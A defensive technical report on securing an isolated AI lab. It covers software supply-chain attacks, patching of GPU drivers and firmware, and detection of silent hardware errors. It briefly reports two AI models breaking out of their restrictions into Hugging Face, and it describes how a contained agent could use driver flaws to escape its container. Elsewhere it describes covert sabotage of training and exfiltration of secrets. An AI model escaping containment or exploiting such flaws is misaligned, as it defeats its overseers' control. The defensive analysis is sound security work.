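Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that Fast16 was almost certainly built by a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) says more cautiously that Iran could plausibly have been using the kind of simulation software Fast16 targeted at the time. SentinelLABS could not identify every targeted program. Whoever the victim was, the malware's design shows that a capable attacker thought it worthwhile to corrupt research results secretly.

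AI training would be a good target for the same method. A tampered kernel could slightly corrupt a small fraction of the updates to a model's weights. The run would finish normally but produce a slightly worse model, and researchers would very likely blame their own ideas. Tampered evaluation code could do more harm with less effort by making a promising method look like a failure. The lab might then abandon the method without ever discovering the tampering.

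A saboteur working from outside an air gap can't see whether the attack is working or correct it if it isn't. But they can download PyTorch, buy the same chips and rehearse, unless the attack depends on the lab's private code. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers could combine tampered software with poisoned training data. A backdoor planted in a model that way would remain in its weights after the lab removed the tampered software.

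Malicious code in the training stack could also steal secrets despite the air gap by hiding them in what the lab sends out on purpose, including its models' answers and sometimes whole models. This would be slow and would take far more skill than any of the package thefts.

### What each defence misses

The easiest defence is to pin hashes in a lock file. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the March attack did not affect the project's own container image because its dependencies were pinned. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" isn't enough because it records only names and versions. If the lab locks a version that is already malicious, the hash only ensures that every install gets the same malicious file.

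Pinning also has to cover whatever a program downloads later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script names a dependency without fixing its version. An attacker publishes a malicious version after reviewers have approved the script. On an isolated network, the next refresh of the mirror would bring in that version, and the script would install it without another review.

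A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and build process produced a file. Investigators of the Ultralytics attack used these records to trace the first malicious versions to the project's normal build process. The later versions had no records, so an installer that required provenance would have rejected them but accepted the earlier ones. It would probably have accepted LiteLLM's October release too, since the project's real pipeline built and signed it. In November LiteLLM stopped signing its container images with a stored key, so attackers have no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign malware.

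A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, with their versions. It can't reveal tampering, because a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 is listed as LiteLLM 1.107.0. It is useful later, when somebody outside discovers the attack and the lab needs to know within minutes which machines are affected. Sonatype recommends carrying fresh vulnerability data across the gap on a schedule and checking the stored lists against it. This check can still miss vulnerable components. When Sonatype examined flight-control software, a third of the components in the finished program had no usable version number, so the scanner recognised their names but couldn't match them to a vulnerable version, and it reported no problems.

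Building from source avoids malware that an attacker added only to the finished package. The public source code of LiteLLM was clean in March, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats the mismatch between source and package as the main lesson of that attack. A lab that compiled Ultralytics itself, without the poisoned cache, would also have avoided the first malicious versions. But building from source does not protect against a malicious maintainer. Linux distributions built xz themselves and still got the backdoor, because the maintainer had hidden malicious code in binary test files and added a build script to the release archive that activated it. The script was not in the public repository. Labs also cannot build closed layers, such as NVIDIA's main libraries, because the source is not available.

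Reproducible builds let a lab check a build system instead of trusting it. If two people compile the same source in the same way and get identical files, an attacker would have had to tamper with both builds. Comparing the files would expose a poisoned cache or a hijacked build server, but not the xz backdoor, because everyone who compiled the same release archive would get the same backdoor. AI packages also take work to reproduce, because differences in compiler version, file paths or timestamps can change the result. A lab could reasonably limit the effort to programs that run on the machines that hold the model weights.

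Behavioural testing means running new software in a staging area, a separate set of machines with fake credentials, and watching what it does. It would have caught nearly all the credential-stealing software in the table, because that software tried to contact an outside server. The test has to use the software as it would be used in practice, because the fake torchtriton did nothing until a program imported it. Other malware may stay inactive even then. The xz backdoor responded only to its owner's key, and fast16 did not install itself on machines with certain security products.

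Detecting sabotage requires a different test, comparing results. The lab can train the same small model with the old and new versions and look for differences. Some will appear even without tampering, because a new kernel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The lab has to tolerate some differences, and a careful attacker can keep the damage within that tolerance. Repeating some calculations on another maker's chips helps more, as long as the two systems share as little imported software as possible. Otherwise both could produce the same wrong results, which is what fast16's designers intended.

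AI-assisted code review makes it practical to read far more of the code a lab imports. A vLLM release contains nearly 600 commits, too many for people to study closely every two weeks. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to search LiteLLM's code. The search found one flaw that let users bypass the login check and another that let a logged-in user take full control of the machine. Both were ordinary mistakes, so the result shows that AI can find dangerous code in a large project, but not that it can find code written to deceive a reviewer. An attacker can test a backdoor against the same model and revise the code until the model finds nothing, or add text to the code to mislead the model.

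AI review is probably most useful when the lab gives the model both the published package and the source and asks it to explain every difference. One of the malicious LiteLLM releases in March contained an extra file of 34,628 bytes, encoded twice to hide its contents. Even a simple comparison with the public source would have found the extra file.

### How long to wait

With a waiting period, the lab holds each release for W days after publication so that other users can find problems first, and imports it only if nobody has reported any. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), several package managers added support for waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 specifically to keep out malicious releases. The study distinguishes these deliberate delays from lag caused by inattention.

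The seven cases in the earlier table give a rough idea of what each choice of W would have avoided:

| Waiting period W | Cases avoided, out of seven | Still let in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | All seven |
| 1 day | 5 | PyTorch nightly, xz |
| 3 days | 5 | PyTorch nightly, xz |
| 7 days | 6 | xz |
| 14 days | 6 | xz |
| 35 days | 7 | None |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes on the first day. Waiting three days, the example PyPI uses, would have avoided no more of the attacks in this sample, but waiting a week would also have avoided the PyTorch attack. The sample is small, and it makes waiting look more effective than it is because it includes only attacks that somebody discovered.

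It also has little bearing on sabotage. The attacks that people found within hours stole credentials or, in the case of Ultralytics, mined cryptocurrency, and the air gap would have blocked both. Waiting would still spare the lab a clean-up and keep out a careless saboteur. But sabotage as careful as fast16 could go undetected for longer than any waiting period a lab would accept.

Waiting delays security fixes. *YUL* (2026), a paper on securing AI coding agents, notes that waiting periods keep projects on outdated dependencies for longer. If a lab needs s serious fixes a year and holds each for W days, it adds s × W days of exposure, counting each vulnerability separately. With 20 fixes a year, that is 140 days at a one-week wait and 700 at five weeks. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as the expected damage from compromises that outsiders would discover that day exceeds the expected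 damage from leaving the vulnerabilities unpatched for another day. An isolated lab can wait longer than a connected one because fewer attackers can reach its unpatched vulnerabilities.

For ordinary packages, waiting a week is a sensible default. This adds no delay if approval already takes two weeks, since the two can run at the same time. With a daily mirror like Livermore's, it would raise the average age of the software from 1.5 days to 8.5 days. Waiting five weeks makes sense for compression tools, compilers and other basic software that changes slowly and everything else relies on. Most stable Linux versions escaped the xz backdoor because they had not yet adopted the new release.

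Waiting works only if staff check the package again before importing it. If a repository manager saves a malicious package during the two hours it is public, the copy stays there after PyPI removes the original. A lab that held that copy for a week and then imported it without checking would gain nothing from the wait. Waiting also depends on someone else installing the package first, as the user whose computer ran out of memory did. If everyone waited a week, discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages without installing them. They seem to be quick. PyPI automatically blocked Telnyx based on reports from people it trusts.

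Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period, particularly at a lab that follows RAND's seven-day deadline for critical updates, because a one-week wait would use up all seven days. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used update tools, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. However, an attacker who controls a project can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The lab can reduce that risk by importing only the few changed lines that fix the vulnerability, which a person can read in an afternoon, and adding them to the version it has already checked.

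## Patching the isolated cluster, including code supplied without source

If the lab can compile a program itself, it can import only the changed lines of a fix. But an accelerator cluster also runs a lot of compiled code that vendors supply without the source. The lab can't repair this code, so it has to wait for the vendor's fix and then install the whole new version.

### What the lab can't rebuild

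| Component | What it does | What an update interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Manages the accelerator's power, memory and security checks | The whole server |
| Closed parts of the driver | Pass programs' requests to the chip | Every job using the server's chips |
| Maths libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN | Carry out matrix multiplication and similar operations | Only the jobs that use them |
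| Network card and switch firmware | Moves data between servers | One server, or every server connected to the switch |
| Management controller firmware | Lets staff restart, monitor and reinstall a server remotely | Usually only remote management |

The management controller is a small separate computer on each server's main board. It keeps running when the server is off, and anyone who controls it can take over the server.

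In 2022 NVIDIA began publishing the source of its kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside Linux with full control of the machine. A lab can read these modules, compile them for its own version of Linux and fix bugs in them. But NVIDIA has moved much of the driver's work into closed firmware that runs on a small processor inside the chip. The modules also work only with the firmware and closed libraries from the same release. NVIDIA publishes each release of the modules as one large change, so a lab that wants a single security fix has to find the relevant lines itself.

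AMD publishes more of its source code. Its kernel driver is part of Linux, and ROCm includes the source of the compiler and most of the maths libraries. In September 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw in this driver. *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* describes a missing check that could let a program crash the Linux kernel, and lists the fix only as planned. With the source available, an isolated lab with good kernel programmers could probably have added the check without waiting for AMD's fix.

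AMD's firmware is still closed, though, so customers have to wait for AMD to fix it. In August 2025 AMD (2025) disclosed flaws in the secure processor built into its accelerators. To fix at least one of them, owners of the MI210 and MI250 needed both ROCm 6.4, from April 2025, and a firmware update released a month later. That flaw's catalogue number dates from 2021, so AMD may have known about it for years.

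### The patch load in 2026

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 flaws in NVIDIA's driver bulletin of May 2026. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 114 on 30 September. Of these, 98 were in the driver, including its firmware, and 16 were in vGPU, which divides one chip among several virtual machines.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Product | Flaws | Highest severity (out of 10) |
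|---|---|---|---|
| May | NVIDIA drivers and vGPU | 14 | 8.8 |
| 22 September | NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, which manages servers | 14 | 9.8 |
| 30 September | NVIDIA drivers | 98 | High (7.0 to 8.9) |
| 30 September | NVIDIA vGPU | 16 | 9.9 |
| November | Intel and AMD products of all kinds | Over 200 | Critical (9.0 or more) |

Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October and 1,090 in November, according to *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026). Each month's total was higher than Microsoft's total for any earlier year. The most likely reason for the jump is AI tools that search code for flaws, since other companies' numbers rose too.

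A lab can leave out many of these patches. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the only critical flaw in NVIDIA's September batch was in the part of vGPU that runs on Linux hosts. A lab that gives whole servers to its own jobs doesn't need vGPU and can remove it. The other 98 flaws are harder to dismiss, since NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and 35 medium.

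The software around the chips needs patches too. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed flaws in NVIDIA's two operating systems for network switches and in Triton Inference Server. The Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), published a week later, included the program that manages the network linking the servers. Two weeks after that, its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed Triton again. An administrator who stopped the cluster for each advisory would have stopped it three times in about three weeks.

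Management software can be the most dangerous part, because it controls every server. NVIDIA's Infrastructure Controller contained the same fixed login for every customer, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), and NVIDIA removed it in version 2.0. In March 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, in AMI's management controller firmware, which several server makers use. The flaw let an attacker on the same network take control of the server without logging in, and attackers were using it by June. AMD gave a severity rating of 9.2 to a flaw in its monitoring program, the Device Metrics Exporter, because anyone who could reach the program over the network could change the chips' settings without logging in.

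In two other important cases, the attack comes inside a file. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a server's GPUs. One flaw in it let a malicious container take over the whole server. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete, so the company issued another in February 2025. In July 2025, the security company Wiz showed that a container with a three-line build file could escape through a different flaw in the toolkit.

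CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability in PyTorch, allowed a saved model to run an attacker's code when a researcher opened it, even with the setting that was supposed to prevent this. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0. Iron Bank's container still had that version nine months after its release, so it was badly out of date but just new enough to include the fix.

### From bulletin to installed patch

When NVIDIA publishes a fix, server makers and Linux distributors usually test it and issue their own advisories. According to dates collected by Luxembourg's computer security centre, CIRCL, Dell followed NVIDIA's bulletin of 24 July 2025 within a day, Lenovo took 20 days, and the Linux distributor SUSE took 41. GCVE's *Nvidia GPU Display Treiber* shows that Dell, HP and Lenovo all followed within six days in October 2025. HP was much slower to issue advisories on flaws in AMD's graphics products in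 August 2025. GCVE's *AMD Radeon Graphics Products* (2025) dates Dell's advisory to 14 August and HP's two to 15 September and 9 October.

A lab can avoid some of this wait by downloading drivers directly from NVIDIA, but management controller firmware normally has to come from the server maker, even when another company wrote most of it. Some flaws become public before a fix exists. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November, with some fixes still pending or unavailable.

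Once the fix is on the isolated network, staff have to drain the servers by giving them no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish or save their progress. Linux can't replace a driver while programs are using it, and most firmware updates take effect only after a restart. An ordinary restart isn't always enough. For three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors, Google Cloud's customers had to update their operating systems, then fully stop their virtual machines and start them again, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

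The lab then has to check that the patch hasn't slowed anything down or changed any results. Security fixes can reduce speed by design. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an optional mode that stops programs from reading data other programs left on the chip, partly by preventing them from running on it at the same time. This slows down a chip that many small jobs share, but a training run that has each chip to itself should slow down much less. Software makers run similar tests before they support a new driver. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software, certified the fix for NVIDIA's January bulletin on 10 February, at least ten days after the bulletin, according to its *NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

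### What one patch costs a cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, all working on one training run. The times below are assumptions for a well-rehearsed team that patches every server at once.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Save the model and stop the run | 0.25 |
| Install the driver and firmware, then restart the servers | 1.25 |
| Test each server and the links between them | 1 |
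| Run a familiar job and compare its speed and results | 1.25 |
| Load the model and resume training | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **4** |

Stopping 20,000 chips for four hours costs the lab 80,000 chip-hours, or $200,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. One such stop every quarter takes 0.18 percent of the year's computing time, a monthly stop 0.55 percent and a weekly one 2.4 percent.

Patching a few servers at a time would lose more computing time here than patching them all at once. With 125 spare servers, the lab could swap in patched machines in 20 rounds. Each round would interrupt the run for half an hour to save and reload the model, and the 20 interruptions together would lose 200,000 chip-hours. Patching in small groups suits servers that run many separate experiments, because only the jobs on the servers being patched have to stop.

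The total also assumes that every server restarts. If one percent fail, the lab loses 25 servers, and without spares the other 19,800 chips sit idle until those servers are running again. A connected lab faces the same losses, but the isolated lab also needs to keep the previous driver and firmware on the classified side. Otherwise, a bad patch would leave the cluster idle while somebody fetched the old version.

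### When a driver branch ends

NVIDIA maintains several driver series, called branches, at once. In its *Driver Lifecycle*, it promises a year of fixes for a production branch and three years for a long-term one, usually every quarter, though the long-term fixes come on a "reasonable effort basis". It promises no fixes for new-feature branches, which are for customers who want to try something early.

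| Branch | Type | First Linux release | Fixes end |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2023 | June 2026 |
| R575 | New-feature | June 2025 | None promised |
| R580 | Long-term | August 2025 | June 2028 |
| R595 | Production | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| R620 | Long-term | November 2026 | November 2029 |

The end dates for R535, R580 and R595 come from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. The release dates and the end date for R620 come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support. Its end date for R580 is two months later than NVIDIA's.

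One air-gapped network shows how easily an owner can end up on the wrong branch. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company looking after a financial firm's isolated servers listed its drivers and asked which ones needed the May 2026 fix. It had no support contract with NVIDIA, and Dell, which made the servers, had sent it there. GCVE (2026) gives the fixed versions for another flaw in the same bulletin, and these very probably contain the fix the company was asking about:

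| Driver installed | Servers | Fixed? | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580.173.02 | 3 | Yes | Nothing for this flaw |
| 580.65.06 | 3 | No | Install a newer R580 driver |
| 535.261.03 or 535.129.03 | 4 | No | Install the last R535 driver or, better, move to R580 |
| 575.57.08 | 1 | No | Change branch |

Eight of the 11 servers lacked the fix. The one in the worst position had NVIDIA's H100 chips and ran R575, a newer driver branch than the R535 used by four others. NVIDIA never updated the R575 driver after its first release, and GCVE lists fixed versions only on R535, R580 and R595, so the owner could get the fix only by changing branch.

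NVIDIA released the last driver in its R535 branch on 28 April 2026. When it disclosed 114 flaws in September, R535 users could no longer expect fixes for any that affected their version. Servers keep working after a branch ends, but nobody outside NVIDIA can repair the closed-source parts of the driver. Moving to R580 is fairly easy because programs built for older CUDA versions generally run on newer drivers, though the lab still has to stop the servers and repeat its tests.

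Old chips can prevent a lab from moving to a newer driver branch. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia confirms upcoming end of driver support* reports that R580 is the last branch for three older generations, including Volta, whose V100 was the standard AI training chip before 2020. A lab with V100s will have no supported driver after 2028. An isolated lab should normally choose a long-term branch and plan its replacement at least a year before support ends.

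### Licences and attestation without a connection

NVIDIA's ordinary drivers and CUDA don't check for a licence, but vGPU does. NVIDIA offers a licence server that customers can run on an isolated network. An administrator takes a small file identifying the server off the network, uploads it to NVIDIA's licensing portal and brings back a file of licences. Customers get vGPU's security updates from the same portal, according to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), so somebody on the unclassified side needs an account there.

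Hardware attestation verifies which firmware a chip is running. The chip signs a report with a key built into it at the factory, and a program called a verifier compares the report with the maker's list of approved firmware. The verifier usually downloads this list and checks online whether the maker has revoked the chip's certificate. On an isolated network, the lab runs its own verifier with imported copies of the list and certificates.

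If staff import new firmware without the matching list, an offline verifier rejects the servers they have just patched. It also cannot detect a revoked certificate until the next import. The software that attestation depends on needs patches too. Kovacs reports critical flaws in the software for Intel's TDX, which relies on attestation and is designed to protect a virtual machine from the server that hosts it.

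### Whether an isolated network can patch slowly

The company with the 11 servers also asked NVIDIA whether it had to patch at all. Its network had no outside connection, and an attacker could use the flaw only if they could already run programs on the server.

Some evidence supports this. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rates all 15 flaws it counts in the May bulletin as low and says they require local access (TechRadar counts 14). Among Microsoft's 1,090 flaws in November, Childs found only one that attackers were already using. That flaw made Outlook send a scrambled form of the user's password to a server the attacker controlled, and an air gap would have blocked the connection.

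But OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the same NVIDIA flaws as serious. OSG is a consortium through which research institutions share computers, so its members run programs for many people they have never met, and anyone with an account could be an attacker with local access.

An AI lab is more like OSG than a bank, because its AI agents write and run programs all day. Any agent that can use a chip has local access to the chip's driver. An agent that tries to get around its restrictions, as two OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, could use a driver flaw to escape its container. It could find an unpatched flaw without the internet if it can read the lists of known flaws that the lab imports for its scanners and check them against the installed versions.

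Insiders have the same access as agents, and outsiders can include an attack in files imported to the cluster. Outsiders could exploit both the container toolkit and PyTorch flaws this way.

Attackers have also become faster at using known flaws. Childs reports that fewer attacks now rely on flaws nobody has fixed, and attributes this to AI being better at "reversing patches" than at finding and exploiting bugs in closed software. An attacker reverses a patch by comparing the old and new versions to find what the vendor fixed. NVIDIA's open kernel modules make this easier, because anyone can read the changes.

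A lab that patches slowly leaves attackers more published flaws to try, as a rough calculation shows. GCVE (2025) keeps a running count of vulnerability records, and as of about October 2026 it listed 326 from NVIDIA over 180 days, or 1.8 a day. If the lab's software is 21 days old on average, about 38 published NVIDIA flaws remain unpatched at any time. If it is 105 days old, the average with 60-day approval and quarterly updates, the number is about 190. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, though many of these are in products the lab doesn't own.

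Keeping up with ordinary releases reduces this number more than the formula suggests, because vendors often release a fix before they disclose the flaw. The accelerator flaws AMD (2026) disclosed in February had been fixed in ROCm releases from August 2024 to July 2025, and those AMD (2026) disclosed in May had been fixed the previous September. NVIDIA's last R535 driver came out three weeks before the May bulletin. PyTorch 2.6.0 was available for eleven weeks before CVE-2025-32434 became public, so a lab two months behind on PyTorch would have had the fix in time, but one four months behind would not.

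An isolated lab can reasonably patch slowly where only outsiders could exploit a flaw, but not where its own agents or imported files could. It should first patch the machines that open imported files, the servers where agents run unreviewed code, and the management network. An enclave that runs only signed code can usually wait for scheduled downtime. Severity ratings are a poor guide to what to patch first. None of the 98 driver flaws in September was rated critical, so a lab that applied RAND's seven-day deadline only to critical flaws could have left them all unpatched, including any that would let an agent escape its container.

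Some flaws don't need an immediate patch because the lab can block access to the faulty part. AMD's advice on its monitoring program included dividing up the network and restricting traffic to it. NVIDIA publishes statements on whether particular open-source flaws are exploitable in its PyTorch container image, and staff can download these and carry them across with the image. If the lab has to stop the cluster for patching, a monthly stop takes up about half a percent of its computing time. The number of people who can import and test the patches before each stop is likely to be a tighter limit.

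## Finding faulty chips and silent errors

Hardware faults stop a large cluster several times a day, and a lab can't schedule them as it can patching. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 model, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The worst faults cause silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error and training continues with that result.

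### How often large clusters fail

During training, each chip usually needs the others' results before it can start the next batch of data, so a single failed chip stops the whole job. If chips fail independently at a constant rate, interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips. On that assumption, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about 47 times a day at Meta's 2024 rate, or about every half hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites the same estimate.

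*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average time between hardware failures in the Llama 3 run as 2.78 hours. That figure matches Meta's data only if it includes the run's 47 planned interruptions.

Newer data from Meta suggest that interruptions increase faster than the number of GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but they put the actual figure at one every 18 minutes. A cluster that size spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may explain part of the difference. Restarting takes up to 10 of those 18 minutes, so the cluster would spend only 44 percent of its time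 training.

Most of these failures produce a detectable error. Memory faults were the largest group in Meta's newer data, at 23 percent, and GPU memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits used to detect when a stored bit has changed. The circuits that do the arithmetic lack this protection, as the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, so a faulty one can give a wrong answer without triggering an error.

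The best count of silent errors comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, checked calculations continuously during 35 million GPU-hours of training.

| Company | Scale | Silent errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 6 interruptions, 1.4 percent of the total |
| Google, Gemini | Not given | One event every week or two |
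| Meta (2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, 5.5 percent of the total, including other numerical errors |
| ByteDance (2026) | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs |

Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so companies that count interruptions probably miss most silent errors. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have a silent error every four days, but staff would notice one only every three or four weeks. The rate should fall as they remove bad chips. ByteDance found 13 of the incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

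### What silent errors do to a model

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors in testing. The researchers paired each with a healthy server and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on both. Their compiler made healthy servers produce identical results, bit for bit, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

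In the worst case, the errors changed the gradient, the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights, by about 5 percent. Over 2,500 training steps, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, looked almost the same on every faulty server as on the healthy one. But the weights on the faulty servers drifted steadily away from those on the healthy one.

That drift may not matter much. When Ma and colleagues adapted an existing model to six question-answering tests, most faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy server's. Their answers differed no more than if the training examples had been shuffled differently. On one server, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on one test, and the finished model got every question wrong. It also scored zero on a second test.

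These were short runs on single servers, so they can't rule out slow damage over months on thousands of chips. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two models of about 130 million parameters. Errors in the queries and keys, which attention uses to weight earlier words, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. A lab that watches only the loss could therefore miss the errors with the most lasting effects.

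### From a loss spike to the faulty chip

A sudden jump in the loss during a run can come from bad data, a bug or a faulty chip. Engineers tend to suspect the code first, and they are often right. Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses in one month's large jobs, 41 to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure. But error messages can also mislead. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that silently corrupted a table used to sort tokens. The program crashed a few lines later, in correct code, with an error about mismatched array sizes.

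The lab first reloads the last good checkpoint and repeats the same steps with the same data. A software bug normally reappears at the same step. ByteDance engineers ran one job ten times from the same checkpoint. Six runs spiked, some at different steps, which suggested a hardware fault.

This test works only if healthy machines give identical results every time, which they normally don't because of rounding. The lab has to make chips combine results in a fixed order, turn off automatic kernel selection and rewrite some kernels. According to Zheng and colleagues, this slowed training by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent. An isolated lab also has to keep the exact software versions used to produce each checkpoint, or it can't repeat the run.

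Next, the lab compares machines. ByteDance's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves that process the same data. It hashes the numbers passing between stages of the model and compares the results. If the hashes differ and nothing shows which half is wrong, a comparison with a third set of machines identifies it. This takes fewer than 100 training steps. Staff remove the suspect group, and training resumes on the other machines within an hour.

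SDCHunter continues the search for the faulty chip offline. It repeats the failed step on the suspect group of GPUs and on a healthy group, then compares the results layer by layer until it finds the first wrong number and the GPU that produced it. Staff then run the vendor's diagnostic tools and replay the same calculation many times to confirm the fault.

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta once worked backwards from a model's weights instead. They found 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly grown enormous, then looked up which server held them and tested it.

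If it is still unclear whether the fault is in the chip or the hardware around it, a technician can move the chip to another server. If the fault moves with the chip, the chip is faulty. If it stays with the original server, the fault is in the board, power supply or cabling. The lab can then ask the vendor to replace the faulty part.

Comparing machines also helps distinguish broken hardware from tampered software. A failing chip gives different results from its neighbours, while a tampered kernel would usually give the same wrong result on every machine. If all the machines give the same result and it looks wrong, the lab should check the software it has imported.

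### How well detectors work

| Method | Tested on | Faulty hardware found |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a public stress test | ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs | 20 percent |
| Watching the loss and gradient | The same GPUs | 25 percent |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | The same GPUs | 30 percent |
| SDCHunter | The same GPUs | 100 percent |
| SDCHunter | Faults that researchers injected | 91 percent |
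| Vendor's diagnostic tests | Eight faulty ByteDance machines | 2 of 8 |
| AEGIS, Lei and colleagues' continuous checks | The same eight machines | 8 of 8 |

SDCHunter's 100 percent is weak evidence, because the percentages fit a sample of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter itself had identified, so it could hardly have missed any. The 91 percent figure is a better guide. The eight machines in the last two rows had also passed stress tests before they entered service, so the vendor's tests look worse here than they would on a random sample. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about 70 percent for NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics.

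Stress tests miss so much because many faults appear only with particular kernels and numbers. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculation that had exposed each faulty GPU, some GPUs failed every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. Testing on delivery isn't enough either, since only a quarter of the faults showed up before the chips entered service and 40 percent appeared after about a year.

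AEGIS avoids this problem by checking the real training run. Some of its checks use calculations that training already does twice to save memory, and it leaves most confirmation for when a chip would otherwise be idle. In production it reduced performance by 0.86 percent, equivalent to losing 172 chips in a cluster of 20,000. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, describes a method that does every operation twice, which reduced performance by 3 to 14 percent in tests on up to 32 GPUs.

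A lab may have to replace closed code to use the kind of check that needs less computation. It can verify a matrix multiplication by adding up the results in two ways, but *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that training mostly uses vendors' closed libraries, which outsiders can't modify. Rounding results to 16 bits also hides small errors, and Lei and colleagues' checksums located faults only when they used the 32-bit sums from inside the calculation. A lab that writes its own matrix kernels can use those sums too.

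### What only the vendor can do

| Task | Can an isolated lab do it? |
|---|---|
| Replay a run and compare machines | Yes |
| Interpret error codes | Mostly, from the vendor's published lists |
| Run the vendor's diagnostics | Yes, after importing them |
| Replace a part | Yes, with trained staff and spares |
| Find the physical cause inside a chip | Rarely |
| Fix closed firmware | No |

NVIDIA's driver reports faults as numbered Xid codes, which were the main warning of faults on the 504-GPU cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery*. NVIDIA publishes a list of what the codes mean, but for some it advises contacting the company. Vendors also have more thorough diagnostic programs that they normally share only with server makers and customers under confidentiality terms. A lab should obtain these before it disconnects. The vendor may want the program's log before replacing a part,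 so the lab should also agree with the vendor in advance on what the vendor will accept if the lab can't send the log.

Vendor help matters less for silent errors than one might expect, because the logs often contain nothing to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that error counters, status registers, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on faulty and healthy GPUs. ByteDance's engineers made considerable progress without such clues. In one case, Lei and colleagues noticed that wrong numbers appeared in a regular pattern across a matrix. They added an instruction that recorded which part of the chip had produced each wrong number, and traced them all to execution unit 94.

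However, they could not repair the unit or see why it had failed. The vendor's analysis of ByteDance's faulty chips suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of their circuits. Few labs have the equipment or chip designs to work that out. Few could diagnose firmware bugs either, such as the one that switched some of Meta's solid-state drives to read-only mode. An isolated lab could only take those drives out of service until a fix arrived.

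### Returning or destroying faulty parts

An ordinary customer sends a faulty GPU back and gets a replacement under warranty. NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue on which the SL5 draft is based, tells organisations to erase equipment before it leaves for repair and to have a designated official approve its removal.

A GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power is off, but the module also has small flash chips that keep firmware, settings and fault records. The lab can't fully inspect closed firmware, and it can't run an erasing program on a module that won't start. An attacker with code inside the network could hide an encryption key or a short description of a training method in the flash, make the GPU appear faulty and wait for the lab to send it out. Staff can't keep the main memory and return the rest, because the memory is in the same package as the processor.

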